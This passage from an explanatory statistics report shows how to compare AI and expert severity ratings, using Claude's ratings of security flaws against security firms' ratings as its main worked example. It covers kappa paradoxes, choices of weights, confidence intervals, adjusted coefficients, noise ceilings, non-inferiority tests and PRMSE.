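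*A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* quotes Feinstein and Cicchetti's 1990 description of this effect as one of two paradoxes of kappa. Kappa can fall even when the raters remain just as accurate. In the table below, two raters sort flaws into critical and not critical. Each is right 90% of the time, their errors are independent, and only the share of truly critical flaws changes.

| Truly critical flaws | Exact agreement | Kappa | When one rater says critical, how often the other does too |
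|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 0.64 | 82% |
| 10% | 82% | 0.39 | 50% |
| 2% | 82% | 0.12 | 22% |

The last column shows a real problem behind the fall in kappa. If only 2% of flaws are critical, most of these raters' "critical" ratings are false alarms, which the other rater seldom repeats. A team that relies on the ratings to find critical flaws is worse off, even though the raters are as skilled as before.

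In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026), pairs of oncologists answered the same questions about cancer patients' files. On simple questions about files from a public intensive-care database, the pairs agreed 75.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.34. On harder questions about files from a Munich hospital, they agreed 74.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.60. The answer to 72.5% of the simple questions was "False", which raised chance agreement to about 62%, compared with about 37% for the harder ones. But the 0.34 comes from only 40 questions and has a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 0.7, so some of the gap may be luck.

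In the extreme case, one rater gives every item the same rating, and kappa is exactly 0 however often the other rater agrees, unless they agree on every item. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for two attributes, although its raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one and all 14 for the other. The second zero must be a software convention, because perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, or an undefined kappa if the raters used only one score.

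The second paradox is that kappa can be higher when the raters use the bands in different proportions. Suppose an AI and a firm agree that 20 of 100 flaws are critical and 40 are not, and disagree about the other 40. If each calls 20 of the disputed flaws critical, kappa is 0.17. If the AI calls all 40 critical and the firm none, kappa is 0.29. An AI that always errs in the same direction can therefore get a higher kappa than one that errs in both directions, even when both agree with the firm on the same number of flaws.

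Sampling also changes how evenly the ratings are spread across the bands. If reviewers checked equal numbers from each of Claude's four bands, and the firms' ratings within each band kept the same proportions as in the table, exact agreement would be 81% and kappa 0.74. Those figures would describe the sample, not the findings Claude actually produces. An evaluator should publish how often each side used each band and how the items were chosen, because readers can't compare the kappa with one from another study without this information.

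### How many bands there are

Merging the ratings in Anthropic's table into two groups, critical or high and medium or low, raises kappa to 0.86. The two sides then disagree on only 95 of the 1,868 findings, because moving a finding from critical to high no longer counts as a disagreement. But kappa depends heavily on where the evaluator draws the line between the groups.

| Split | Exact agreement | Kappa |
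|---|---|---|
| Critical against the rest | 91.9% | 0.65 |
| High or critical against the rest | 94.9% | 0.86 |
| Everything else against low | 98.1% | 0.60 |

The lowest kappa goes with the highest agreement because so few findings are low. The linear kappa of 0.77 is a weighted average of these three kappas, so it hides a weak result at either end of the scale. Merging levels can also lower kappa. Combining high and medium while keeping critical and low separate gives 91% agreement but a kappa of only 0.67.

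Merging scores can change which AI system looks best. *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery* compared three models with an expert consensus. The models gave scores from 1 to 5, which the researchers merged into three categories before calculating linear weighted kappa. They then tried two other ways of merging the same scores.

| Categories | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
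|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2, 3, 4–5 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 1–3, 4, 5 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 1–2, 3–4, 5 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

Claude had the highest kappa under the researchers' main rule, and Gemini had the highest under the other two. Under the main rule, the models' exact agreement with the consensus was almost the same (50.6%, 51.2% and 51.8%), and GPT-5.2 had the highest agreement despite having the lowest kappa. The researchers concluded that their data did not support any ranking of the models by categorical agreement.

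Moll and colleagues also merged categories. A senior haematologist sorted the AI's departures from the expert answers into six types, and a second doctor re-sorted 46 of them without seeing the first result. Kappa was 0.67 for the six types and 0.80 after the researchers merged them into three levels of severity. Both figures are useful, because the first measures agreement on what went wrong and the second measures agreement on how bad it was.

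Quadratic kappa also tends to rise with the number of bands under a wide range of conditions, while linear kappa is less sensitive to that number (Brenner and Kliebsch, 1996, *Dependence of Weighted Kappa Coefficients on the Number of Categories*). Suppose two raters' underlying impressions of severity follow bell curves with the same average and spread, and correlate at 0.8. If both raters split their impressions into two bands at the average, kappa is 0.59 whatever the weights. If they use a very large number of equally wide bands, quadratic kappa approaches 0.80 and linear kappa 0.55, while unweighted kappa falls towards 0 because the raters almost never choose the same band.

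A quadratic-weighted kappa from a ten-point scale is not comparable with one from four severity bands. The evaluator should calculate kappa on the bands that people actually use, and should decide before seeing the ratings whether to merge any of them. If a deadline depends on whether a flaw is rated high or above, kappa for that two-way split is also worth reporting, as long as the four-band kappa appears beside it.

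### Which weights the evaluator chose

The choice of weights moved kappa from 0.53 to 0.74 for the seven items in *Beyond Training*. In *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability*, two experts' ratings gave a kappa of 0.55 with no weights, 0.66 with linear weights and 0.77 with quadratic weights. The guide also calculated each kappa with three definitions of chance agreement, which changed the result by at most 0.01, compared with up to 0.22 for the choice of weights.

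When quadratic kappa is well above unweighted kappa, most disagreements are between neighbouring bands. When it is below unweighted kappa, as in Anthropic's table, that suggests extreme disagreements. The evaluator should therefore report unweighted kappa beside whichever version the study fixed in advance.

In a study as small as *Beyond Training*, one rating can change kappa as much as the choice of weights. If its raters had agreed on one of the two items they disputed, quadratic kappa would have been 0.87 instead of 0.74. The paper calls its estimate fragile and the raw counts the more transparent summary.

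### How precise the figure is

A common way to find an interval for kappa is the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the ratings already collected. For Anthropic's table, it works like this:

1. List the 1,868 findings, each with its two ratings.
2. Draw 1,868 findings at random from the list, returning each one before the next draw. Some findings will appear several times, and about 37% will not appear at all. Keep each finding's two ratings together.
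3. Calculate kappa for the new sample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 10,000 kappas.
5. Sort them and remove the lowest 250 and the highest 250. The rest span the 95% interval.

With this many findings, the result should be close to the 0.75 to 0.80 that the standard formula gives. For the seven items in *Beyond Training*, the probabilities can be calculated exactly. The author put five of the seven in the same category, and about 9% of draws contain only those five, which makes kappa 0. Another 9% or so contain neither of the two disputed items, which makes kappa 1. Since more than 2.5% of draws fall at each end, the 95% interval runs from 0 to 1 with any of the three kinds of weights.

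These steps assume that the findings are independent, but a firm that misunderstands one project's rules may misjudge several flaws in that project. Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 projects by November, or about 7.5 per project. If every project has 7.5 findings and agreement on two findings from the same project is correlated at 0.1, the variance is 1 + 6.5 × 0.1 = 1.65 times as large and the interval is 28% wider. Drawing whole projects instead of single findings in step 2 accounts for this correlation. Moll and colleagues drew whole patients when they compared AI systems, because each patient had several questions.

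The bootstrap also cannot produce a disagreement that isn't in the data. If two raters agree on all 14 items, they will agree perfectly in every bootstrap sample, although their true rate of agreement could be as low as 77%. An exact binomial interval is better for small samples with no disagreements.

Rare bands determine how many items a study needs. For one band against all the others, a large-sample formula gives the number of items *n* for an interval of plus or minus *w*:

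n = (1.96 / w)² × (1 − κ) × [(1 − κ)(1 − 2κ) + κ(2 − κ) / (2π(1 − π))]

Here κ is the expected kappa and π is the share of items in the band, which the formula assumes is the same for both raters. For a kappa of 0.7 and an interval of plus or minus 0.1, it gives these numbers:

| Share of items in the band | Items needed | Of which in the band |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 196 | 98 |
| 20% | 314 | 63 |
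| 10% | 569 | 57 |
| 5% | 1,090 | 55 |
| 2% | 2,662 | 53 |

The total number of items needed rises steeply as the band gets rarer, but the number needed in the band itself stays between 50 and 65 for any band holding a fifth of the items or less. A simple rule is therefore to collect about 60 items in the rarest band that matters, or about 100 if nobody can guess kappa beforehand. Claude rated only 34 findings low and the firms rated 55 low, so the kappa of 0.60 for low against the rest is uncertain by about 0.12 either way, even though the table contains 1,868 findings.

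*Development of a fully deep learning model* (2025), a study that measured how consistently dentists classify unerupted canine teeth, planned for 96 cases based on about 20% positives and a margin of 0.2. It reports that the calculation made no assumption about the true kappa. By the formula above, 96 cases are exactly enough if kappa is 0, but the margin grows to 0.23 if kappa is 0.3. Even a margin of 0.2 is wide, since with a measured kappa of 0.6 the true value could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8. An evaluator should give the interval with every kappa, state whether findings, projects or patients were resampled, and give the number of items in each band.

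### Words such as "substantial"

Many papers describe kappa in words using the scale from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). A kappa below 0 is poor, up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. Landis and Koch called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists sorted patients into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. The neurologists chose the same class for 43% of the patients in Winnipeg and 48% of those in New Orleans, with unweighted kappas of 0.21 and 0.30. Both kappas count as fair on this scale, although the neurologists disagreed about more than half of the patients.

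The labels also change with every choice described above. The kappa in *Beyond Training* is moderate without weights and substantial with quadratic weights. The kappa for Anthropic's table is substantial with four bands, almost perfect when the bands are merged into two by splitting just below high, and moderate when low is compared with the rest. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a statistics teaching text, presents Landis and Koch's scale alongside a slightly different one by Altman and notes that what counts as good agreement depends on how the ratings are used. For example, agreement that is good enough for sorting a backlog may be too low for deciding whom to wake at night.

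An evaluator can leave out the labels and state what the figure means in practice. In Anthropic's table, for example, the firm and Claude chose different bands for 225 of 1,868 findings, about one in eight, and their ratings differed by two or three bands for 39 of those.

### The dispute over adjusted coefficients

Some researchers respond to the first paradox by replacing kappa. The simplest replacement is prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), which *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) reports alongside kappa and Gwet's AC1. PABAK assumes that chance would spread the ratings evenly over the bands, so with four bands chance agreement is 25%. For Anthropic's table, PABAK is (0.880 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.84. It depends only on exact agreement and the number of bands, so it adds no information beyond them. With two bands, the same 88% agreement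 would give 0.76.

The argument for AC1 is more developed. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) gives an example in which two raters classify 125 people as having or not having a trait and agree on 94.4% of them, but kappa is −0.02. Gwet finds this absurd, assuming that raters who are not guessing are right. Under that assumption, when nearly everybody belongs to one category, ratings concentrated in that category are a sign of knowledge, so little of the agreement can be luck. AC1 for these raters is 0.94.

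Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that with two categories, AC1's baseline for chance agreement is the rate at which independent raters would be expected to disagree. As the categories become less even, this rate falls, so AC1 rises for the same observed agreement, even though uneven categories make chance agreement more likely. Two raters who each call a random 5% of flaws critical, without looking at them, would agree on 90.5%. Their kappa is 0, but their AC1 is 0.90. In Vach and Gerke's example, both raters use one category for 90% of items and disagree as often as those rates allow. Kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76.

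In Gwet's simulations, AC1 was closer to the true reliability than competing coefficients were. Vach and Gerke reply that this is unsurprising, because Gwet defined "true" with the same model from which he derived AC1. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations by Konstantinidis, Le and Gao in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa, and they recommend it for small samples with lopsided categories. This stability is an advantage, but AC1 doesn't replace kappa, because the two estimate different quantities.

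Whether a high or a low coefficient is more appropriate depends on whether raters who put nearly everything in one category know that it belongs there or choose it by default, and the ratings alone can't show which. In Gwet's example, the two raters gave seven "trait absent" ratings between them, but never to the same person. If the goal were to detect the trait's absence, as the goal in triage is to detect critical flaws, their ratings would be useless for that purpose and a coefficient of 0.94 would be misleading. If both raters had looked carefully and the few differences were slips on clear cases, the kappa of −0.02 would understate their reliability.

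For severity ratings, the rare bands usually matter most, which favours kappa. There is no harm in reporting AC1 as well, but Vach and Gerke and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* both warn against applying Landis and Koch's labels to it, because it is usually higher than kappa. On the 1,373 findings that both sides rated high or critical, kappa is 0.68, PABAK 0.82 and AC1 0.87. Restricting the table to those findings lowered kappa by 0.10 and raised AC1 by 0.02. A paper that reports only an adjusted coefficient should therefore publish the counts, so that readers can calculate kappa.

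### The least a study should publish

*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* advises always checking kappa for each category. Agreement per band is easier to read and nearly as informative. It is the percentage of a band's uses, counting both sides, where the other side gave the same finding the same band. Claude and the firms used critical 491 times in total. They both rated the same 170 findings critical, which accounts for 340 of those uses, or 69%.

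| Band | Times used, both sides | Agreement | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 491 | 69% | 65–74% |
| High | 2,350 | 92% | 91–93% |
| Medium | 806 | 91% | 89–93% |
| Low | 89 | 61% | 49–73% |

The overall figure of 88.0% mostly reflects the two middle bands. Five items are enough for readers to check any comparison of this kind and recalculate it in other ways. Anthropic published the first two. The last column gives the values for Anthropic's table, using linear weights as an example and treating the findings as a random, independent sample.

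| Item | What it prevents | Anthropic's table |
|---|---|---|
| Full table of counts | Hidden merging or filtering | 16 counts, 1,868 findings |
| Exact agreement, and agreement within one band | A kappa that nobody can interpret | 88.0% and 97.9% |
| Kappa, with weights named in advance | Choosing the most flattering version | 0.77 |
| 95% interval | Reading too much into a small sample | 0.73 to 0.80 |
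| Agreement for each band | A common band masking a rare one | 69%, 92%, 91%, 61% |

Agreement within one band should never be reported alone. If Claude and the firms had assigned ratings at random, each using every band as often as they actually did, they would still be within one band of each other on 91% of these findings. An AI that rated every finding high, without reading any code, would be within one band of the firms on 97.1%.

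## Comparing the AI with the experts on equal terms

If experts agree with each other only moderately, even a perfect AI will agree with them only moderately, because part of each expert's rating is error that nobody else could predict. The best agreement any rater could reach with a given reference is called the noise ceiling. A correlation of 0.65 between an AI's scores and an expert's is very good if the ceiling is 0.70 and rather poor if it is 0.95.

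### The noise ceiling

The ceiling follows from treating each score as the sum of truth, shared error and private error. Suppose the true scores of a set of flaws have a variance of 1, and the experts share no error but each adds private error with a variance of 1. Two experts' scores then correlate at 1/2 = 0.50. A rater who always gives the true score correlates with one expert at 1/√2 = 0.71, which is the highest correlation possible for a rater whose errors are independent of the experts' errors.

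Now suppose that half of each expert's error variance is shared, so that the variances are 1 for truth, 0.5 for shared error and 0.5 for private error. Each expert is as accurate as before, but two experts now correlate at 1.5/2 = 0.75. A rater who always gives the true score still correlates with each expert at 0.71. A rater who gives the truth plus the shared error correlates with each expert at 1.5/√(1.5 × 2) = 0.87.

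| Correlation | All error private | Half the error shared |
|---|---|---|
| One expert with another | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Rater who always gives the truth, with one expert | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Same rater, with the average of ten experts | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Rater who copies the shared error, with one expert | – | 0.87 |
| Same rater, with the average of ten experts | – | 0.98 |

If all the experts' error is private, adding experts raises the ceiling to nearly 1. If half of the error is shared, a perfect rater can't score above 0.82 however large the panel is, while the copier's score approaches 1.

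### Why matching the experts proves less than it seems

Many validation studies conclude that an AI agrees with experts as well as they agree with each other. If all the error is private, an AI that correlates with an expert at 0.50 must correlate with the truth at 0.71, as an expert does. But one expert is a low standard here. An expert's squared error averages 1, the same as that of a rater who gives every flaw the average score, though that rater could not put the flaws in order. The average of three experts correlates with the truth at 0.87, so a team that uses three would get worse ratings if it replaced them with an AI that matches one.

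When the experts share errors, the same conclusion shows very little about how closely the AI's ratings follow the truth. In the example, an AI's correlation with one expert is 0.71 times its correlation with the truth plus 0.5 times its correlation with the shared error. An AI that matches the experts' 0.75 could therefore correlate with the truth at anything from 0.42 to over 0.99. At the low end, its ratings mostly reproduce the experts' shared mistakes. A rater who always gives the truth would correlate with each expert at only 0.71, below the experts' 0.75.

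An AI can also agree with experts more often than they agree with each other, even if it understands the flaws no better than they do. Two experts may disagree because of either one's private error. If the AI rates more consistently than a person does, an AI–expert pair contains less private error than a pair of experts.

The comparison is still useful. If an AI agrees with the experts much less than they agree with each other, either it is worse than they are or it is better in a way that someone should be able to demonstrate on particular cases. But the comparison has to be fair, and there are several ways to get it wrong.

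### Pairs against pairs

In the simplest fair design, several experts and the AI rate the same items independently. The evaluator calculates one statistic, such as linear weighted kappa, for every expert-expert pair and every AI-expert pair, then compares the two averages. With seven experts, there are 21 expert-expert pairs and seven AI-expert pairs. Resampling the items gives a confidence interval for the difference between the averages.

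*How to Evaluate Medical AI* (Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues, 2025) uses this design to calculate a ratio. Seven resident physicians read 360 conversations between a patient and a doctor, and each listed three possible diagnoses per conversation, as did eight language models. The ratio is the average agreement between a model and the physicians divided by the average agreement among the physicians. A value above 1 means that the model agreed with the physicians more than they agreed with each other. For the single most likely diagnosis, the ratio was 1.15 for DeepSeek-V3, 1.13 for GPT-4o and 0.88 for Llama-405B.

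The paper also defines a lenient version, which divides the model's agreement with the physician closest to it by the agreement of the two physicians who agree least. All eight models passed this version for the most likely diagnosis, including three whose average ratio was 0.88. This is unsurprising, because an AI can pass while agreeing with the experts far less, on average, than they agree with each other. For example, if pairs of experts agree on 40% to 70% of cases, averaging 55%, and an AI agrees with them on 25% to 45%, averaging 35%, the lenient ratio is 45/40 = 1.13. Recruiting one careless expert would also make it easier for every AI to pass.

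Kopanichuk and colleagues suggest that AI models can be more consistent than human experts, and their figures fit that, but greater consistency doesn't show that the models were right more often. In the shared-error example above, the same kind of ratio would be 0.94 for the rater who is always right and 1.15 for the copier. In half of the conversations, two physicians acted out a scenario with a disease fixed beforehand. For those conversations, the researchers could also have checked whether the models or the physicians named the disease more often.

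Gleason grading has a longer record of such comparisons. Pathologists use it to grade prostate cancer by how far the tissue has lost its normal structure, and specialists often disagree. Ström and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and grading of prostate cancer in biopsies*, compared their AI with 23 specialists who had graded the same 87 biopsies. The AI's average kappa with the specialists was 0.62, and the specialists' own averages ranged from 0.60 to 0.73. The AI was within the specialists' range, as the study concluded, but near the bottom.

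The PANDA challenge, a public competition, then drew 1,290 developers, who worked with 10,616 digitised biopsies. Bulten, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and Gleason grading of prostate cancer*, tested the leading algorithms on new biopsies from the United States and Europe. The algorithms' quadratic kappas with expert uropathologists were 0.862 and 0.868, respectively. These are much higher than 0.62, but the biopsies and the kind of reference were different, so the gap doesn't show how much the technology had improved.

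In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Based Gleason Grading Algorithms "in the Wild"*, Faryna and colleagues (2024) again compared graders in pairs. They collected biopsy images from many sources and had ten pathologists, five PANDA algorithms and two commercial products grade them. Quadratic kappa ranged from 0.777 to 0.916 between pathologists and from 0.617 to 0.900 between an algorithm and a pathologist. The best algorithms were comparable to the pathologists, but the weakest algorithm-pathologist pairs agreed much less than any two pathologists did. A hospital choosing one product needs that product's average kappa with the pathologists, because the range reported here pools all seven algorithms.

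### Leaving one expert out

Evaluators often prefer to compare the AI with a panel's combined rating, which contains less individual error than one expert's rating. When they then compare an individual expert with the same panel, it is a mistake to include that expert's own rating in the combined rating.

If three experts sort flaws into critical and not critical by tossing coins, each expert will match the majority vote 75% of the time, because an expert is outvoted only when the other two both disagree with them. An AI that also tosses a coin will match the vote 50% of the time. The experts will appear to be 25 points better than the AI, even though all four are guessing.

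The effect is similar when the raters have real skill. In the example where all the error is private, each expert correlates at 0.82 with the average of all three, while an AI exactly as accurate as one expert correlates at 0.61. A perfect AI would get only 0.87 and look barely better than the experts. The fair comparison leaves out one expert at a time and measures both that expert and the AI against the average of the other two, which gives 0.58 for both. Measuring the AI against all three experts but each expert against the other two would be unfair to the experts, because an average of three is less noisy than an average of two.

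*Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction* (Zhong, Porto and colleagues, 2026) reports the accuracy of raters whose own votes helped decide the correct answers. An AI and hospital staff extracted eight facts from reports of stroke operations. For each fact, two senior physicians and four medical students used a weighted vote to settle 20 cases where the AI and the staff disagreed. Each physician's vote counted 0.7, and the students' votes counted from 0.1 to 0.4. Measured against the result of that vote, the physicians were at least 95% accurate on every fact. But they held 1.4 of the 2.2 votes, so their answer counted as correct whenever they agreed with each other, and their accuracy mostly measures how often they agreed.

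The first-year students had only 0.1 of a vote each, so their accuracy is much less inflated. Comparing them with the AI is still difficult, because the researchers chose only cases where the AI had disagreed with somebody. The AI is more likely than usual to be wrong on those cases, but there is no similar reason to expect more errors from the students.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, developed leaving one expert out into a statistical test with a yes-or-no result. An evaluator needs at least three human raters and at least 30 items, and the paper recommends 50 to 100. For severity bands, it works as follows:

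1. Set one expert aside.
2. For each flaw, find the share of the remaining experts who gave the same band as the AI, and the share who gave the same band as the excluded expert.
3. Count the flaws on which the AI's share is at least as high as the expert's, and the flaws on which the expert's is at least as high as the AI's. Ties count for both. Dividing by the number of flaws gives each side's advantage probability.
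4. Test whether the AI's advantage probability is greater than the expert's minus a margin, called ε. The margin allows the AI to be slightly worse because it is cheaper.
5. Repeat for every expert, and correct the p-values for having run several tests.
6. The AI passes if it beats at least half of the experts in this sense.

Suppose the panel has three experts and 100 flaws. The excluded expert is closer to the other two on 20 flaws, the AI is closer on 16, and they tie on 64. Ties count for both, so the advantage probabilities are 0.84 for the expert and 0.80 for the AI. The average difference is 0.04 in the expert's favour, with a standard error of 0.06. With a margin of 0.2, the paired t-test in step 4 gives a statistic of (0.04 − 0.2)/0.06 = −2.7 and a p-value of about 0.005. The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction compares the three p-values, from smallest to largest, with 0.009, 0.018 and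 0.027. If the other two experts gave similar results, the AI would pass. With a margin of 0.1, the p-value would be 0.16 and the AI would fail.

The result therefore depends heavily on the margin. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the humans are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. They reason that replacing experts saves more money, so a larger loss of quality is acceptable. When they varied the margin, almost every model passed on almost every dataset at margins above 0.3, and almost none passed below 0.05. For severity ratings, avoiding mistakes probably matters more than saving expert time, since a wrongly rated flaw may stay unfixed. Calderon and colleagues accept any margin that researchers can justify, including by the consequences of mistakes. A security team could reasonably require 0.05 or 0.1 and collect more ratings.

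Ties can also let a bad AI pass. In one dataset, experts scored the consistency of written summaries from 1 to 5 and gave 89% of them a 5. The model Mistral-v3 also gave mostly 5s and passed, while other models that used more of the scale did not. An AI that rated every flaw high could benefit in the same way if most flaws really were high. Calderon and colleagues offer a correction that gives more weight to items whose majority rating is rare.

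The test rewards agreement with the panel. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal AI under their test always gives the panel's majority vote (or its average, for numerical scores). If the excluded expert voted with the majority, the AI ties with that expert. If not, excluding the expert removes a vote for the expert's answer and none for the AI's, so the AI wins. The proof holds whether or not the majority is right.

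The Scope judgment in CVSS shows the consequence. On the flaws where Changed was the correct answer, about 60% of the scorers in the study by Wunder and colleagues chose Unchanged. Suppose three scorers judge many such flaws independently, each with a 60% chance of choosing Unchanged. An AI that always gives the correct answer will be further from the other two scorers than the excluded scorer is on 21.6% of flaws, and closer on 9.6%. With a margin of 0.1, it cannot be expected to pass, however many flaws the evaluator adds. An AI that always gives the wrong answer will be further away on only 6.4% of flaws and closer on 14.4%, so with enough flaws it will pass even with no margin.

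Where a single trusted expert has rated each item, Calderon and colleagues suggest a variant in which the evaluator recruits less qualified people and tests whether the AI matches the expert better than they do. This would suit Anthropic's findings, each of which apparently went to one security firm. Junior analysts could rate a few hundred of the same flaws, with the firm's band as the reference. An evaluator could cheat by recruiting very weak analysts. Calderon and colleagues admit that their procedure can't fully prevent this, and ask researchers to publish who the raters were, how well they agreed and what they answered.

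### Non-inferiority and its margins

The margin makes the alternative annotator test a non-inferiority test, in which the evaluator has to show that the AI is not worse than the experts by more than a stated amount. This is stricter than reporting "no significant difference". A study of 20 flaws will rarely find a significant difference, so a poor AI could be declared equal to the experts because the study was small. In a non-inferiority test, a small study usually fails to show that the AI meets the standard.

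A tighter margin requires more rated flaws. Suppose the AI and the excluded expert match the reference equally often, and on 30% of flaws only one of them does. An evaluator then needs about 740 flaws to have an 80% chance of showing that the AI is no more than 5 percentage points worse, or about 185 flaws for a margin of 10 points.

An equivalence test is stricter than a non-inferiority test, because it requires the AI to be neither much worse nor much better than the experts. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and McKay, 2025) used one to test whether a model could join a group of human raters without being distinguishable from them. The test supported this for film ratings (p = 0.004) but not for judgments about political statements (p = 0.155). A low p-value here is evidence of similarity, so 0.155 means that similarity was not established and doesn't show a difference. For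 severity ratings, a non-inferiority test is usually the better choice, because closer agreement with the experts is no reason to reject an AI.

Both tests need the same people to rate every item, which rarely happens with software flaws. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It draws a random sample of items with three human ratings for each and calculates Krippendorff's alpha, then replaces one of each three ratings with the AI's and recalculates. It repeats this several hundred times, and the AI passes if, in at least 95% of the repetitions, alpha falls by no more than a margin of one-tenth of the gap between the humans' alpha and 1. If the experts' alpha is 0.60, the mixed panel's may be as low as 0.56. Only two of the three pairs in a mixed panel include the AI, so this margin lets those pairs disagree about 15% more than pairs of experts do.

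Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%) with one standard way of prompting, and in 95 (47%) with each model's best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. The dataset mattered more than the model. Every model passed on restaurant reviews, and none passed on four of the datasets. None of the datasets included severity ratings of software flaws, so the overall pass rate is weak evidence of how a model would do on those.

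The strongest evidence that passing the test indicates accuracy comes from a set of small photographs whose correct labels are known. People labelled them correctly 94% of the time on average. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. In simulations with 200 items, 98% of the AIs that were more accurate than the humans passed, compared with fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate.

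The photographs are an easy case, though, because people who are right 94% of the time can't share many errors. Omar and colleagues say that their test cannot detect errors the AI shares with the humans. The margin also grows as the humans agree less. In their simulations, an AI that answered at random began to pass once the humans' alpha fell below 0.1, so they advise against using the test when alpha is below 0.2. By that threshold, raters who agreed as little as Wunder and colleagues' scorers did on Scope could not serve as a standard, and the evaluator would have to settle the scoring rule first.

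### Correcting for a noisy reference

The tests above compare the AI with people. Another approach estimates how well the AI would agree with a reference that had no private error. For correlations, the usual method is the correction for attenuation, the weakening that noise causes:

corrected correlation = AI–expert correlation / √(expert–expert correlation)

If the AI correlates with an expert at 0.60 and two experts correlate at 0.50, the corrected figure is 0.60/0.71 = 0.85.

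People who build automated essay scoring have long worked on this problem, since two teachers often give the same essay different marks. Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, showed how badly the uncorrected figures can mislead. They simulated 10,000 essays with known true scores, 200 human raters of varying quality, and 25 scoring systems. The same scores from one good system correlated at 0.69 with the average of two raters who agreed poorly and at 0.86 with the average of two who agreed well.

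The usual adjustment, which subtracts the correlation between the machine and a human from the correlation between two humans, did not solve the problem. For that one system, the result ranged from −0.05 to −0.30 depending on the raters, and some nearly perfect systems ranked below mediocre ones that had been tested on different raters. A ratio has the same weakness. If the experts had only private error, a perfect AI would have a ratio of 1.41 when they correlated at 0.50 and 1.12 when they correlated at 0.80. The ratios in *How to Evaluate Medical AI* can therefore rank models compared with the same seven physicians, but not models compared with different ones.

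Loukina and colleagues recommend the proportional reduction in mean squared error, or PRMSE, which estimates how much of the variation in the true scores the AI's scores account for:

PRMSE = 1 − (average squared error of the AI against the true scores) / (variance of the true scores)

Nobody can observe the true scores, but we can estimate both quantities if two people have scored some of the items. In the example where truth and private error each have a variance of 1, suppose an AI's own error has a variance of 0.3 and two experts score every item.

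1. Half of the average squared difference between the two experts estimates the private error variance, which is 1.
2. The AI's average squared error against the experts' average score is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. Subtracting half the private error variance leaves 0.3.
3. The variance of the experts' average is 1.5. Subtracting the same half leaves 1.
4. PRMSE is 1 − 0.3/1 = 0.70.

Without the correction, the result would have been 1 − 0.8/1.5 = 0.47, and only 0.35 against a single expert. RSMTool's *Evaluation Metrics*, the documentation for a program that evaluates scoring systems, gives a version of the formula for studies where only some items have two scores. It also warns that PRMSE can fall below 0 when the AI is very bad, and exceed 1 when too few items have two scores to estimate the raters' error.

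The method requires raters who are independent and assigned at random, and whose errors are unrelated to each other's. It also requires numerical scores, so it could use CVSS scores but not the four bands. The published double scores for software flaws aren't suitable either, because many were probably not independent, which would make the formula remove too little noise.

None of these corrections removes error that the experts share. In educational testing, the "true score" is the average that an unlimited number of independent ratings would approach, so it includes any mistake the raters have in common. In the shared-error example, the rater who always gives the truth would have a PRMSE of 0.67 and the copier would have 1. The correction for attenuation gives them 0.82 and 1. An evaluator should therefore describe a corrected figure as agreement with the experts' shared view.

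There is also no widely accepted criterion for a large enough PRMSE, as Casabianca et al. note in their work for the Educational Testing Service. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) reports PRMSE beside quadratic weighted kappa and suggests comparing the AI's PRMSE with a second human rater's. That makes sense as long as readers know the human rater's PRMSE, because beating a rater with a low PRMSE shows little. If two raters correlate at *r* and have only private error, a single rater's PRMSE is 2 − 1/*r*, which is 0.75 when *r* is 0.80 but 0 when *r* is 0.50.

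### How consistent each side is with itself

An AI can rate the same flaw differently on different runs, just as a person can change their mind. *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview*, the security company Tenable's account of a month of testing, reports that the number of findings and their severity rankings varied by as much as 30% between runs with an identical prompt. Tenable doesn't define the 30%, and the figure combines inconsistency in finding flaws with inconsistency in rating them. To measure only the inconsistency in rating, an evaluator has to give the model the same set of flaws on every run.

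The repeat ratings described earlier don't show whether AI or people rate more consistently, because the models rated web requests and the people rated software flaws that had proved hard to score. A fair comparison would use the same flaws for both. People need a gap of some weeks between ratings so that they don't remember their answers. An AI starts each run without memory of the last, so it can repeat the task at once, but identical prompts test only its randomness. The evaluator should also reword the description, change the order of the details and repeat the test whenever the supplier updates the model, because the wording, order and model version will all vary in use.

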